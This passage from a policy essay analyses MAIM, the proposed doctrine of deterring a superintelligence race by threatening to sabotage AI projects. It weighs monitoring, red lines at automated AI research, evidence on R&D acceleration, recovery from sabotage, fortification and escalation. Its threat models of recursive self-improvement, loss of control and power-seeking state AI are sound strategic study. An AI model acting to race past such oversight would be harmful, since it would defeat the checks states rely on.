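Compute remains a useful limit on what a project can do. Colossus 2 has about 18 times Horinger's computing capacity, so the Chinese site would need methods about 18 times as efficient to get the same results from a training run of the same length. A tenfold improvement would still leave it with little more than half the American site's effective capacity. The best argument for watching hardware is that, as long as frontier work needs enormous data centres, a country without them is unlikely to win the race by surprise. Hardware is a much weaker guide to the gap between two countries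 that both have such data centres, because the one with better methods could be well ahead.

Outsiders were still arguing about DeepSeek's resources in 2026. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* describes analysts using a leaked transcript of remarks by the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, to assess what DeepSeek could realistically do with its reported compute. The transcript was more informative than photographs of buildings on this question, which matters greatly to foreign governments.

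The last comparison is the least favourable to MAIM. An inspector with access to enriched uranium can estimate how many weeks or months it would take to turn it into a bomb, but knowing the size of every AI data centre in the world would not allow anyone to make a comparable estimate for superintelligence.

### What spies could add

Defenders of MAIM expect governments to use spies rather than rely on photographs. Hendrycks and Khoja think laboratory security is poor, and Arnold, who disagrees with them about much else, calls it "shockingly lax" even at the largest American companies. A spy who could read a laboratory's internal messages might learn which methods it was using, how well they worked and whether it had begun to automate its research. The nuclear record supports this argument, since exiles and intelligence agencies exposed Natanz and Fordow before inspectors did.

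However, Arnold thinks Chinese laboratories are probably much harder to infiltrate than American ones, because they have close ties to a government that faces few limits on surveillance at home. Foreigners can study the many models that Chinese companies publish, but not the ones still in development. Mutual deterrence requires each country to know enough about the other's projects to make a well-timed threat, and China might know this much while the United States has to guess.

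Spying may also speed up the race it is meant to monitor, because a spy who can see how a rival's best model works can often steal the method. A government that expects spies can feed them false information, and one that fears sabotage has a strong reason to make its progress look slower than it is. Arnold adds that botched spying missions nearly caused dangerous escalations during the Cold War, even though the superpowers tolerated much of each other's espionage.

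Poor security is also an unreliable basis for monitoring, because AI companies have good reason to improve it to keep out criminals and competitors, whatever they think about deterrence. Precautions against theft would also make it harder for foreign agents to check that a laboratory is not building superintelligence, leaving rival governments less certain about its work.

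## Would a rival know in time that a red line had been crossed?

MAIM's proponents draw the red line at an intelligence recursion, their term for fully automated AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a developer running 10,000 copies of an AI that can do world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year.

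They chose this red line because a recursion might bring a sudden lead and a loss of control, and because nobody could rehearse its later stages without risking disaster. Hendrycks and Khoja add that rivals would not know what to expect from a vague threshold such as "AGI". Automated research is at least an activity that a government can decide whether to start.

A spy with access to a laboratory's records could look for signs that its AI research had become fully autonomous, such as how much compute goes to AI systems running experiments, how fast new models improve, and whether people still choose the experiments and judge the results. All of these are matters of degree, including human involvement. A laboratory could keep a few people signing off on decisions they no longer understand, and truthfully deny that its research was fully autonomous.

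### How far automation had gone by late 2026

Much of the public evidence concerns Anthropic. In June 2026, Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* that it was handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems, but that none could yet design and build its own successor unaided. According to Fortune (2026), Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged, and engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025.

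More code does not mean proportionally more research. Thomas Kwa of METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, argued in a July METR note that the rise in code implied coding agents alone had more than doubled what individual researchers could do.

Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes with new models, did not describe full automation. In July Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 5 was "not close to substituting" for its research scientists and engineers, and in September it still placed Claude Fable 5.1 well below them.

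Outside testers broadly agreed, but they became less certain over time. In June METR (2026) tried Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find the upper limit of its abilities. The model still sometimes misread subtle instructions, and it chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. METR concluded that the model probably could not reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks. In November METR (2026) thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, but was not sure. *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* (Buntz, 2026) describes a July preprint by university researchers and the UK AI Security Institute in which agents also failed at open-ended work.

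Research had nevertheless sped up a great deal. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on eleven weeks of unusually close access to the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's internal capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

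Doubling the rate of AI progress takes much more than doubling research effort, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Better models come partly from more computing power and partly from better methods, and researchers supply only the methods. If each normally contributes half of the progress and computing power grows as before, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Finding better methods also takes experiments, which need computing power. In Cotra's simple model, researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so tripling the rate of discovery with the same computing power takes nine times the labour. Ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out. She estimates, with great uncertainty, that AI now multiplies Anthropic's research labour by about ten. The company's staff informally reported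 a factor of about 12.

A foreign government that saw only the laboratory's models would therefore underestimate how much AI was adding to its research labour. By the time the models were improving twice as fast as before, AI might already have multiplied that labour tenfold.

### A threshold that insiders could not place

Anthropic has set a threshold for automated research well short of a recursion. As Cotra summarises the July 2026 version, the company meets the threshold when it sees or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and can plausibly attribute the increase to AI. Anthropic had far better information than any foreign government could get, but still could not say clearly whether it had met the threshold.

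In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the document was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the threshold.

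In early November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thought the company already had. Days later Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and decided that the model did not trigger the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026) disputes that decision in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

This dispute was partly about the difference between 1.9 and 2.0, and a government would not go to war over that. But the methods for settling such questions were also becoming less useful. Anthropic's best task-based tests had become too easy for its models, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on that document. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes an earlier judgement that rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. In February METR (2026) reported that its experiment on programmers'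 productivity had become unreliable, largely because many developers refused to take part if they had to work without AI.

Anthropic also changed the threshold during the year. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists an "updated threshold for automation of AI R&D" in its table of contents. A company may have good reasons to refine a definition, but if a rival can redefine the red line, a state has to keep its own record of where the line was.

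From inside the laboratory, then, automation appears gradual. Nobody at Anthropic or METR claimed that it had reached full autonomy. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* likewise predicts that AI researchers will arrive gradually, with each frontier laboratory's effective workforce growing from thousands to tens of thousands and then hundreds of thousands.

Outsiders have even this picture only because Anthropic let evaluators in. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers move faster. A Chinese official trying to judge Anthropic's progress would want that same evidence, and so would a Chinese laboratory trying to catch up. Outsiders may also be looking at models that are no longer the company's most capable. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026)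 reports that in August Anthropic disclosed it had built a model more capable than Mythos 5 and had not released it.

### Why critics distrust the line

Abecassis predicted much of this in April 2025. In the MIRI essay he compares it to "salami slicing", in which an aggressor takes a little at a time so that no single slice justifies a response. He expected AI's contribution to research to increase smoothly. Delaney describes a hardware version, in which the United States keeps adding compute and enlarging its training runs without making a jump that would prompt China to intervene.

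A laboratory can cross a red line without intending to deceive anyone, since AI abilities tend to advance together. Abecassis adds that developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do. They can also improve a model considerably after its main training, through further training or through software that lets it work on long tasks by itself. A model that an inspector tested and found harmless in March might no longer be harmless in September.

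Abecassis also objects that the line comes too late. A state that waits for fully automated research is waiting until the last possible moment, because the same systems that write software acceptably one month might be designing a decisive weapon soon afterwards. Gradual automation makes this worse, because each year of partly automated research brings AI closer to superintelligence before the line is crossed.

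### The case for a blurred line

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. They point out that law constrains people even though it relies on deliberately loose words such as "reasonable", while tax law, which tries to avoid such words, is unusually fragile. In Delaney's military example, nobody knows exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, but Russia would probably be more aggressive if it knew that nothing would happen.

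The comparison works up to a point. Both sides can see on radar when a pilot who has gone too far turns round, but a laboratory that has automated 70% of its research cannot easily show a foreign government that it has gone back to 60%. Uncertainty about where the red line is also encourages caution only if a state expects a response at some point as automation increases. If years of acceleration bring no response, its leaders may reasonably conclude that the next step is safe too.

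A mild early response could correct that impression, as Hendrycks and Khoja expect. Delaney thinks China would begin with cyberattacks and small-scale sabotage, leaving time for negotiation. Starting with a mild response is probably the best answer to salami slicing, because it can be proportionate to a small step, unlike a threatened large-scale attack. But the target has to notice the response and understand it, which covert sabotage makes difficult.

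Hendrycks and Khoja answer the concern about lateness by saying that most projections allow months or years between a recursion and superintelligence. If that gap proved too short, they say, inspections would let states agree on earlier red lines. Abecassis finds this argument circular because states are supposed to win inspections by threatening sabotage, but without inspections they cannot monitor the line that the threat is meant to enforce. He thinks states could avoid this problem only by threatening things with no clear link to dangerous AI, which other states would resist as blackmail.

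### How long would there be to respond?

Published estimates differ mainly over whether faster AI progress would lead to still faster progress. Hendrycks wrote in a post that Abecassis quotes that a recursion "would likely take months and be discernible". METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models in which automation compresses many years of progress into months. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research group Forethought estimated in 2025 that full automation had about a 60% chance of producing more than three years of progress in under a year, and about a 20% chance of producing more than ten. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes more sceptical observers, who see today's use of AI in laboratories as much more mundane than the start of a feedback loop.

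Cotra gives the shortest recent figure. She writes that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, likewise thinks full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away on such an extrapolation, though he acknowledges that bottlenecks could prevent this.

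A toy calculation shows how much the time remaining depends on how quickly progress keeps accelerating. Suppose superintelligence is ten years away at the old rate of progress, and the rate has now doubled. If it doubles again after each further year's worth of progress, measured at the old rate, the first year's worth takes six months, the next takes three, and all ten take about a year. If the rate rises by only 20% each time, all ten take two and a half years. If it doesn't rise any further, they take five.

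Suppose the rival waits until progress is ten times as fast as it used to be, the speed-up in Hendrycks and colleagues' example. With doubling, progress reaches that speed after ten and a half months, six weeks before superintelligence. With 20% steps, it takes 29 months, and only five weeks remain because nine of the ten years' worth of progress are already done. The slower path gives far more warning, but a government that waits for the line to be crossed gains nothing from it. If superintelligence were 20 years away at the old rate, the slower path would leave about six months.

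In that time a government has to detect the recursion, confirm it, decide what to do and act. METR needed eleven weeks inside Anthropic, with the company's cooperation, and still gave a wide range. Israel bombed Osirak eight months after Begin proposed the strike, although Kennedy took only about a week in 1962 to decide to blockade Cuba. The cyber operations Maschmeyer studied took 3 to 31 months, but a state can do most of the preparation for such an operation beforehand.

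The table compares the time two invented governments would need to respond with the time left after research becomes fully automated. The first government has spies in place and plans ready. It needs four weeks to detect a recursion, four to confirm it, one to decide and one to act, for a total of ten weeks. The second starts from nothing and needs three months to detect a recursion, three to confirm it, two to decide and four to act, for a total of a year.

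| Estimate | Main assumption | Time left | Enough for 10 weeks? | Enough for a year? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest case in the debate | Experiments and chips hardly slow the work | Days to weeks | No | No |
| Toy calculation with doubling | Full automation comes at ten times the old rate | About 6 weeks | No | No |
| Hendrycks | Thousands of AI systems do all the research | Months | Probably | Probably not |
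| Steady tenfold speed-up | Ten years' worth of progress remains | 1 year | Yes | Barely |
| Upper end of Hendrycks and Khoja's range | None given | Years | Yes | Yes |

Hendrycks and Khoja are right that months could be enough, but only if a government has prepared long before the line is crossed and is willing to act on its first good evidence. Delaney adds that China may be caught unawares if takeoff is very fast. If takeoff is very slow, the United States may never get a decisive advantage, so there may be nothing worth attacking over. MAIM fits best when progress takes months or a few years, which is fast enough to frighten a rival but still leaves it time to intervene.

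A rival now seems less likely to be taken completely by surprise than to be unsure when to respond. In November 2026, anybody in Beijing could read that Anthropic was moving about twice as fast as before. Deciding when to respond is the harder problem, because the change is gradual and each month looks much like the last.

### Drawing the line earlier

Abecassis would set the red line earlier, at activities outsiders can see, such as producing advanced chips or concentrating compute in large data centres. Deterrence would then aim to prevent the development of advanced AI altogether, rather than catch its most dangerous stage. A foreign government can find a very large data centre far more easily than it can tell what its computers are doing, and construction takes long enough to leave time for talks.

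He concedes that this would delay some of AI's benefits. That delay also affects deterrence, because a state that gives up more by complying is harder to deter. In the earlier arithmetic, racing could bring a gain of 100, the project cost 10, and a sabotaged state also suffered a punishment of 50. Suppose that rivals would notice a recursion 60% of the time and a forbidden data centre 95% of the time, and that once they notice either, they act 80% of the time and succeed in 80% of attempts. The chance of being stopped is then 38% under the late line and 61% under the early one.

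A late red line that lets a complying state keep commercial AI worth 20 deters racing only if sabotage has a 47% chance of success, so a 38% chance is too low. An early line that makes complying worth nothing requires a 60% chance, which is barely met. If the early line also makes the state dismantle things it already values at 20, the required chance rises to 73%, and the line fails to deter racing. With these invented numbers, the best line freezes the largest projects and leaves existing services alone.

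A red line based on computing power would be hard to maintain. The United States and China have both already built very large AI data centres, so a limit would either require them to demolish some or be high enough to permit a great deal of dangerous research. As methods improve, the same chips can train more capable AI, so the limit would have to keep falling while commercial demand for compute kept rising.

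States are also less willing to enforce a red line that is drawn early. A government may risk war over a rival's fleet of automated AI researchers, but it is much less likely to do so over a half-built data centre that could end up serving chatbots. Abecassis asks why states, apart from imposing export controls, do not already threaten or sabotage AI projects to stop progress. One plausible answer is that the danger still looks too uncertain this early to justify anything stronger.

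## Would sabotage stop an AI programme or only delay it?

Even if a government recognises in time that a rival has crossed a red line, it still has to set the project back far enough to matter. Hendrycks and Khoja hope to delay dangerous projects for some years, while Delaney counts a six-month delay as success. But a state that expects to lose only time has much less reason not to race. In the earlier calculation, sabotage that destroyed only half the gain from racing did not make racing unprofitable, even if the sabotage was certain to happen, unless the attacker added some further punishment.

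### What a project could lose

Hendrycks and Khoja consider frontier AI development unusually vulnerable to sabotage. It needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that companies could not easily put them underground. They think the supply chains for the best chips are fragile enough that powerful states could block them for months or years. They also point to lax laboratory security, though that judgement dates from September 2025 and companies have had strong reasons to improve since.

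Delaney adds that even if the United States defended its programme successfully, the time and money spent might let China catch up. He also thinks suspected tampering could keep the United States from trusting its own models with sensitive military work. In that case sabotage would delay the military advantage even if the models still ran.

### What it could recover

In the MIRI essay, Abecassis expects developers to recover from most sabotage. They track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference before training ended and could then return to an earlier saved version. They would lose the work done since that version and the time spent finding the fault. He also points out that AI hardware varies from site to site and belongs to many organisations, which makes it hard for any one attack to reach most of it. In the tabletop exercises mentioned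 earlier, even military strikes never halted AI development, though this was partly due to the designers' assumptions about recovery.

Wildeford and Delaney note that companies can rebuild destroyed data centres and move training elsewhere. In an emergency, a government might also take over chips that normally serve commercial customers. Researchers would keep their knowledge, and copies of their models could survive at other sites.

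*Against racing to AGI* goes further and argues that deterrence could slow AI progress but not stop it permanently, because better algorithms and chips do not depend on large data centres in particular places. With enough of these improvements, developers would eventually be able to go beyond today's frontier without large data centres.

However, a copied model is of limited use without enough chips to run it. Delaney makes this point about theft, arguing that a shortage of compute might keep China from competing even if it had the same models as the United States. The point applies equally to a developer that saved its model but lost its hardware.

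How long such a loss lasts depends on how fast new chips arrive. Suppose that a country's stock of AI chips doubles every year, and that it loses half the stock while new chips keep arriving on schedule. The stock returns to its former level in about seven months, or about eleven if the country loses 90%. The lag shrinks as the industry grows. After losing half its chips, the country reaches four times its original stock two months later than it would have without the loss. These figures leave out the time needed to replace buildings and power supplies. They also assume that the supply of chips continues, which Hendrycks and Khoja doubt.

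### Hundreds of targets

In 2025 Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr raised a more basic objection, that the threat at the centre of MAIM is not credible because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Mazarr has since restated this argument. In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller adds that crippling the American AI industry by physical attack would take "more than a few low-casualty pinpricks".

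A supporter of MAIM can answer that a rival needs to stop only the project that has crossed the line, and that one project may depend on far fewer sites. This is a good answer if the work cannot be moved, but a government determined to build superintelligence could move it to one of many other data centres.

A limited attack is easier to threaten credibly than a broad one, but the target can recover from it sooner. To prevent recovery, an attack would have to disable most of a country's AI industry, and that country's government would probably treat this as the start of a major war.

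In March 2026, Amazon confirmed that the war with Iran had damaged three of its data centres, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. Banks and payment companies were among the businesses that suffered outages. Amazon warned that repairs would take a long time and advised customers in the region to move their work to its data centres elsewhere.

Customers who had copies of their data in other regions could resume work long before Amazon repaired the buildings, which supports the view that an AI programme could recover from sabotage. But these buildings provided ordinary cloud services. A project that needed hundreds of thousands of advanced chips would have far fewer sites it could move to, and might have to displace other users there.

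### What a delay could buy

A short delay may be enough if the race is close. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in 2025, so a six-month American setback could have closed the gap. The same setback would achieve less once automated research had opened a wide lead. If the rival needed three years at its current pace to reach the leader's position, a six-month halt in the leader's progress would let the rival close only a sixth of the gap.

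The rival might close the gap faster by stealing the leader's model. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, a reader defending MAIM argues that theft is itself a kind of maiming attack, because it narrows the capability gap between the two states. But a government that hoped to copy the leader's research would lose by disrupting it. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let American companies reach AGI first, then copy their work and try to put the technology to better use.

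However, Mueller notes that a state too far behind to catch up could accept damage to its own AI programme in return for greater damage to the leader's. Such a state would be hard to deter by threatening to retaliate against its AI programme.

Delay could also give governments time to negotiate and researchers time to make AI safer. *Against racing to AGI* describes this as the main attraction of deterrence, especially if a catastrophe seems near and nobody yet knows how to prevent it. But six months is not long for diplomacy. Earlier arms control agreements with verification took years of research and negotiation, as another chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues points out. An attack might also make the two governments less willing to talk.

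Not everyone would spend the extra time from a delay on safety. *Against racing to AGI* warns that a long standoff would encourage states to build AI systems suited to defeating a powerful adversary, which might make those systems more inclined to seek power for themselves. The paper adds that states would want AI that favoured their own interests even without a standoff, so it is unclear how much worse a standoff would make the problem.

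A saboteur would have to keep succeeding to turn a delay into something like a halt. Suppose a project is six months from superintelligence, and each successful attack comes just before it finishes and sets it back six months. Holding the project off for five years would take ten successes in a row. If each attack has an 80% chance of working, the chance that all ten work is about 11%. The true figure could well be lower, because the target would learn from each attack and improve its defences. A government that relied on repeated sabotage would need an agreement, or some other change in the rival's plans, before one of its attacks failed.

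### Delay without an attack

The United States already slows Chinese AI development by restricting exports of advanced chips. China finds it harder to slow American development this way, because American companies and their partners in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands produce most of the best AI hardware.

Chinese developers have partly avoided the restrictions by using Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. In November 2026 the United States began to require licences for advanced chips in overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained. The Business Times reported that month, in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, that the Chinese AI company Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access entirely. The report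 relied on unnamed sources and gave the company's forecast rather than a measured delay.

If the forecast is right, Moonshot would release about two major models in two years instead of four. Each would arrive at least six months later than it otherwise would have, which is enough to meet Delaney's standard for successful sabotage. The number of releases is only a rough measure of progress, since a company that releases models less often may improve each one more. But if the company's rate of progress did halve, it would fall another six months behind every year, while a project that recovered from a single attack would fall no further behind.

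Export controls have their own limits. DeepSeek built R1 despite them, and Huawei has equipped a large data centre with Chinese chips. A lasting chip shortage gives Chinese companies a reason to develop more efficient methods and China a reason to make better chips. Controls may also make the sabotage that MAIM threatens more likely, because China has more reason to sabotage American projects if it loses hope of staying close behind the United States.

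### Whether to fortify

MAIM's proponents advise against fortification, but they do want to keep terrorists and other thieves from getting model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. RAND's researchers would protect much more. Mazarr recommends concealing, dispersing and hardening AI infrastructure and adding spare capacity. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want a more resilient AI ecosystem, partly to deter conflict.

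The two aims of MAIM are partly compatible, because a company can guard copies of its model closely without building its data centre to withstand missiles. Computer security is harder to divide this way. In 2024 RAND researchers published a scale of five security levels for model weights. Level three should stop criminal groups and insiders, while level five is meant to stop even the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. Delaney suggests that people who favour MAIM should not want companies to pursue level five, so that rivals can see what a project is doing and disrupt it without using missiles. In principle, a laboratory that stopped at level three would be vulnerable only to capable governments.

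That arrangement would be hard to maintain. As AI makes sophisticated attacks cheaper, criminals will be able to do more of what only governments can do now, and a defence that lets governments in may also let criminals in. If a foreign government steals a copy of a company's model, the company cannot take it back, and the model is then only as safe as that government's security.

A chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues offers a reason for rivals to want each other's laboratories secure. The United States and China would both generally prefer the other's nuclear weapons to be well guarded, and neither gains if a small state or a terrorist group steals an advanced AI model. Because AI security is so difficult, the chapter suggests, the two countries may have to choose between working together to secure both their systems and leaving both insecure. A joint effort would protect the models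 from theft, but it would also remove some of the access that MAIM relies on.

Private companies might not cooperate with a policy of keeping American AI vulnerable to sabotage. Mueller thinks such a policy would be hard to carry out because the industry is so large, has so much duplication, and is mostly owned by several private companies. He also observes that the superpowers were vulnerable to each other's missiles mainly because missile defence is physically difficult, not because the United States wanted to be vulnerable.

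States have agreed to remain vulnerable before. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 strictly limited American and Soviet missile defences, and it lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. But neither country gave up much protection, because neither had a defence that could stop a large attack. A state that could protect its path to superintelligence from sabotage would give up far more by agreeing to remain vulnerable.

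The commenter who defended MAIM under Wildeford and Delaney's essay accepts that AI projects may not stay vulnerable to sabotage by default. If AI development comes to depend less on centralised compute, states that value the standoff might have to agree to keep their compute in large, visible sites. The commenter adds that a state could enforce some of this alone, for example by threatening to sabotage any project that tried to build a large underground data centre.

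A state that makes such a threat treats fortification as evidence of a bid for dominance, as Hendrycks and Khoja do. This evidence is weaker the more other states would fortify for ordinary reasons. Suppose one government in ten is planning a bid, and 90% of those governments fortify their projects. If 60% of the others also fortify, to keep out criminals or prepare for an unrelated war, a rival that sees fortification should put the chance of a bid at about 14%. If only 5% of the others fortify, the chance is about 67%.

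After the damage in the Gulf and the warnings about AI-enabled cyberattacks, any large AI company has ordinary reasons to protect itself, so a rival can infer little from backups, guards and better computer security. It could reasonably infer more if a government moved its most advanced project into a mountain and refused to discuss the project's purpose.

Mueller argues that many resilience measures pose little or no threat to other countries because they add little offensive military power. This is persuasive if those countries have secure ways to defend themselves. But a state that sees sabotage as its last protection against domination will feel less safe every time its rival's project becomes harder to disrupt, whatever the rival's motive. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its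 rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Because fortification takes time, such a country would also have a reason to attack before the work was finished.

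## Would sabotage lead to war?

Major powers have often attacked each other in secret without going to war. In *Secret Wars* (2018), the political scientist Austin Carson argues that governments hide military interventions partly to keep a conflict from growing, and that their rivals often help keep the secret. During the Korean War, Soviet pilots fought American ones in aircraft with Chinese or North Korean markings. American leaders knew but said nothing, because they feared the public would demand retaliation against the Soviet Union.

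A rival's intelligence service may recognise an attack that the public never hears about. The attack could then serve as a private warning that leaves both governments free to back down. This gives MAIM's supporters a partial answer to the worry that covert sabotage cannot send a warning.

Cyberattacks have been especially unlikely to cause escalation, meaning more severe or more widespread hostilities. Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan gave several reasons in *Strategic Studies Quarterly* in 2019. A state that wants to retaliate with a cyberattack may not have access to a suitable target in time. The effects of the attack are uncertain and often small, and carrying it out may make a secret method or source of intelligence unusable afterward. Because most cyberattacks do limited harm, the victim also seldom has a good reason to respond with military force.

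Public opinion may also make war less likely. In a survey experiment published the same year, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider gave Americans scenarios in which an enemy attacked the United States by different means. Respondents were less willing to support retaliation with force after a cyberattack than after other attacks, even when they judged the damage comparable. Schneider had earlier found similar restraint among players in war games that the US Naval War College ran between 2011 and 2016, though neither players nor survey respondents bear a president's responsibility.

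A cyberattack can take the place of military force. After Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, President Trump approved air strikes, then called them off. US Cyber Command disrupted Iranian computer systems instead, and the two countries did not go to war that summer.

### Why an AI project may be different

Most of this evidence comes from attacks with limited aims. The Soviet pilots fought over Korea, and a Soviet attack on an air base in California would have been much harder to ignore. Under MAIM, states would threaten to sabotage some of a rival's most valuable economic assets on the rival's own territory.

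Such attacks would also be harder to keep secret. Customers of a large American data centre would notice if it failed. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, adopted a rule requiring listed companies to report a serious cyberattack within four business days of judging it important to investors, unless the government asks for a delay on security grounds. The Chinese government could probably conceal an attack for longer. If only one of the two governments can keep an attack secret, the restraint that Carson describes may fail.

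Borghard and Lonergan's argument depends on cyberattacks doing limited harm, so it would apply to an attack that briefly interrupted a training run but not to one that stopped a project for a year. Karl Mueller, in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, is certain that some attacks would be too subtle, limited or ambiguous to provoke a nuclear response. But he adds that nobody, including the victim, is likely to know in advance where the threshold for such a response lies.

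The risk of escalation also depends on timing. Jason Healey and Robert Jervis argued in 2020 that cyber operations can relieve pressure between states when relations are fairly calm, but can make an acute crisis worse. MAIM's supporters want states to sabotage a rival when it seems about to win a race for survival, which would be an extremely acute crisis.

Even a small risk of war adds up over repeated attacks. If each of the ten acts of sabotage in the earlier example had a 1% chance of starting a war, the total risk would be about 10%. If each had a 5% chance, it would be about 40%. A 1% chance might be right for covert interference that the target could repair in weeks. A 5% chance seems more plausible for attacks that kept taking away what a government regarded as its best hope of safety, though nobody has the data to estimate either.

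### The hair trigger

Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Michael Mazarr warned of a hair-trigger balance. It would come from each side's fear of learning too late that the other's AI had become dangerous, and a misread sign could then lead to an attack. Mazarr has since written that MAIM would lock in "a mutual threat to start a war over ambiguous conditions".

In the hair-trigger argument, a government chooses to attack because it has misjudged its rival. Mueller writes that there is strong historical evidence against accidental wars, but the argument does not depend on them.

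A calculation shows when a government should wait before attacking. Suppose that its rival may be close to a decisive advantage, and that an attack would reduce the government's expected loss by 60 if the rival is close and by nothing if it isn't. In either case, retaliation would add an expected loss of 15. If the government waited a month, it would learn whether the rival is close, but by then it might be too late to attack. The table shows how high the chance of being too late must be for attacking now to be the better choice, and how this changes if the expected loss from retaliation doubles.

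| Chance that the rival is close | Retaliation costs 15 | Retaliation costs 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 78% | Attacking never pays |
| 60% | 22% | 67% |
| 90% | 4% | 11% |

A government that is only mildly suspicious should nearly always wait, so poor intelligence alone doesn't create a hair trigger. The danger comes when a government is strongly suspicious and has little time left to act. At 60% suspicion, it attacks if it sees more than a 22% chance of missing its opportunity, even though there is a 40% chance the project is harmless. The last column suggests that nuclear weapons would still encourage patience by making retaliation more frightening.

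### What the threat adds to the race

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race itself. They have a point, since a government that feared subjugation would watch its rival just as closely, and consider attacking it, even if nobody had written a doctrine about doing so. The useful comparison is therefore between a race in which states rely on threats of sabotage and one in which they do not.

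Relying on threats adds some dangers. Military planners prepare attacks in advance, which gives leaders an option in a crisis that they might otherwise have lacked. The other side knows this and is more likely to mistake an ordinary breakdown for the start of an attack. In her chapter of the volume, Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period before AGI in which states cannot judge each other's abilities, and that a faster and more open race might be safer. If she is right, the delay that makes sabotage attractive also gives governments more time to misjudge each other. Miles Brundage, another contributor, disagrees with her because he thinks speed makes companies and governments careless.

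MAIM might also remove some dangers. If deterrence works, fewer states will race. Escalation ladders and inspections could prevent some misunderstandings. Remote data centres would reduce deaths in an attack, but they could also make attacks more tempting. Mueller notes that a government can make retaliation seem more likely by placing possible targets near civilians. Moving data centres away from cities would make retaliation seem less likely, so states might be more tempted to attack, even if each attack was less likely to start a war.

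Whether the threat of sabotage lowers the risk of war depends on how many races it prevents. Suppose that without the threat there is a 60% chance of a race, and a 10% chance that a race leads to war. The total risk of war is then 6%. Suppose that with the threat, the chance of a race falls to 30%, but the chance that a race leads to war rises to 25%, and even if nobody races there is a 3% chance that a false alarm leads to war. The total risk rises to 9.6%. If the other figures stay the same, the threat reduces the risk of war only if it cuts the chance of a race below about 14%.

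Talks and inspections could change this result. If they halved both risks of war under MAIM, the total would be 4.8%, below the original 6%. But if governments agreed to the same measures without threatening each other, and the measures halved the original risk too, the total would be only 3%. The disagreement is then about whether governments would agree to such measures without being threatened, and Hendrycks and Khoja think they would not. The two could also accept some additional risk of war if the threat made an uncontrolled superintelligence much less likely, since these figures cover only the risk of war.

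### Would superintelligence end nuclear deterrence?

The strongest motive for attack is the belief that a rival with superintelligence could do whatever it wanted. James Fearon argues in his chapter in the same volume that it could not. Nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon concludes that even enormous economic growth from AI would not let the winner conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

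The winner could escape this condition only by destroying nearly all its rival's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack or by building an almost perfect defence. Fearon thinks a successful surprise attack would require thousands of uncertain steps to go right, with no rehearsal under real conditions. If 1,000 independent steps each had a 99.9% chance of working, all of them would work only about 37% of the time. At 99.99% each, that would rise to about 90%, which still leaves about one chance in ten of retaliation. The steps would not be fully independent, and spare weapons could make up for some failures, but an attacker could not know how reliable its estimate of success was.

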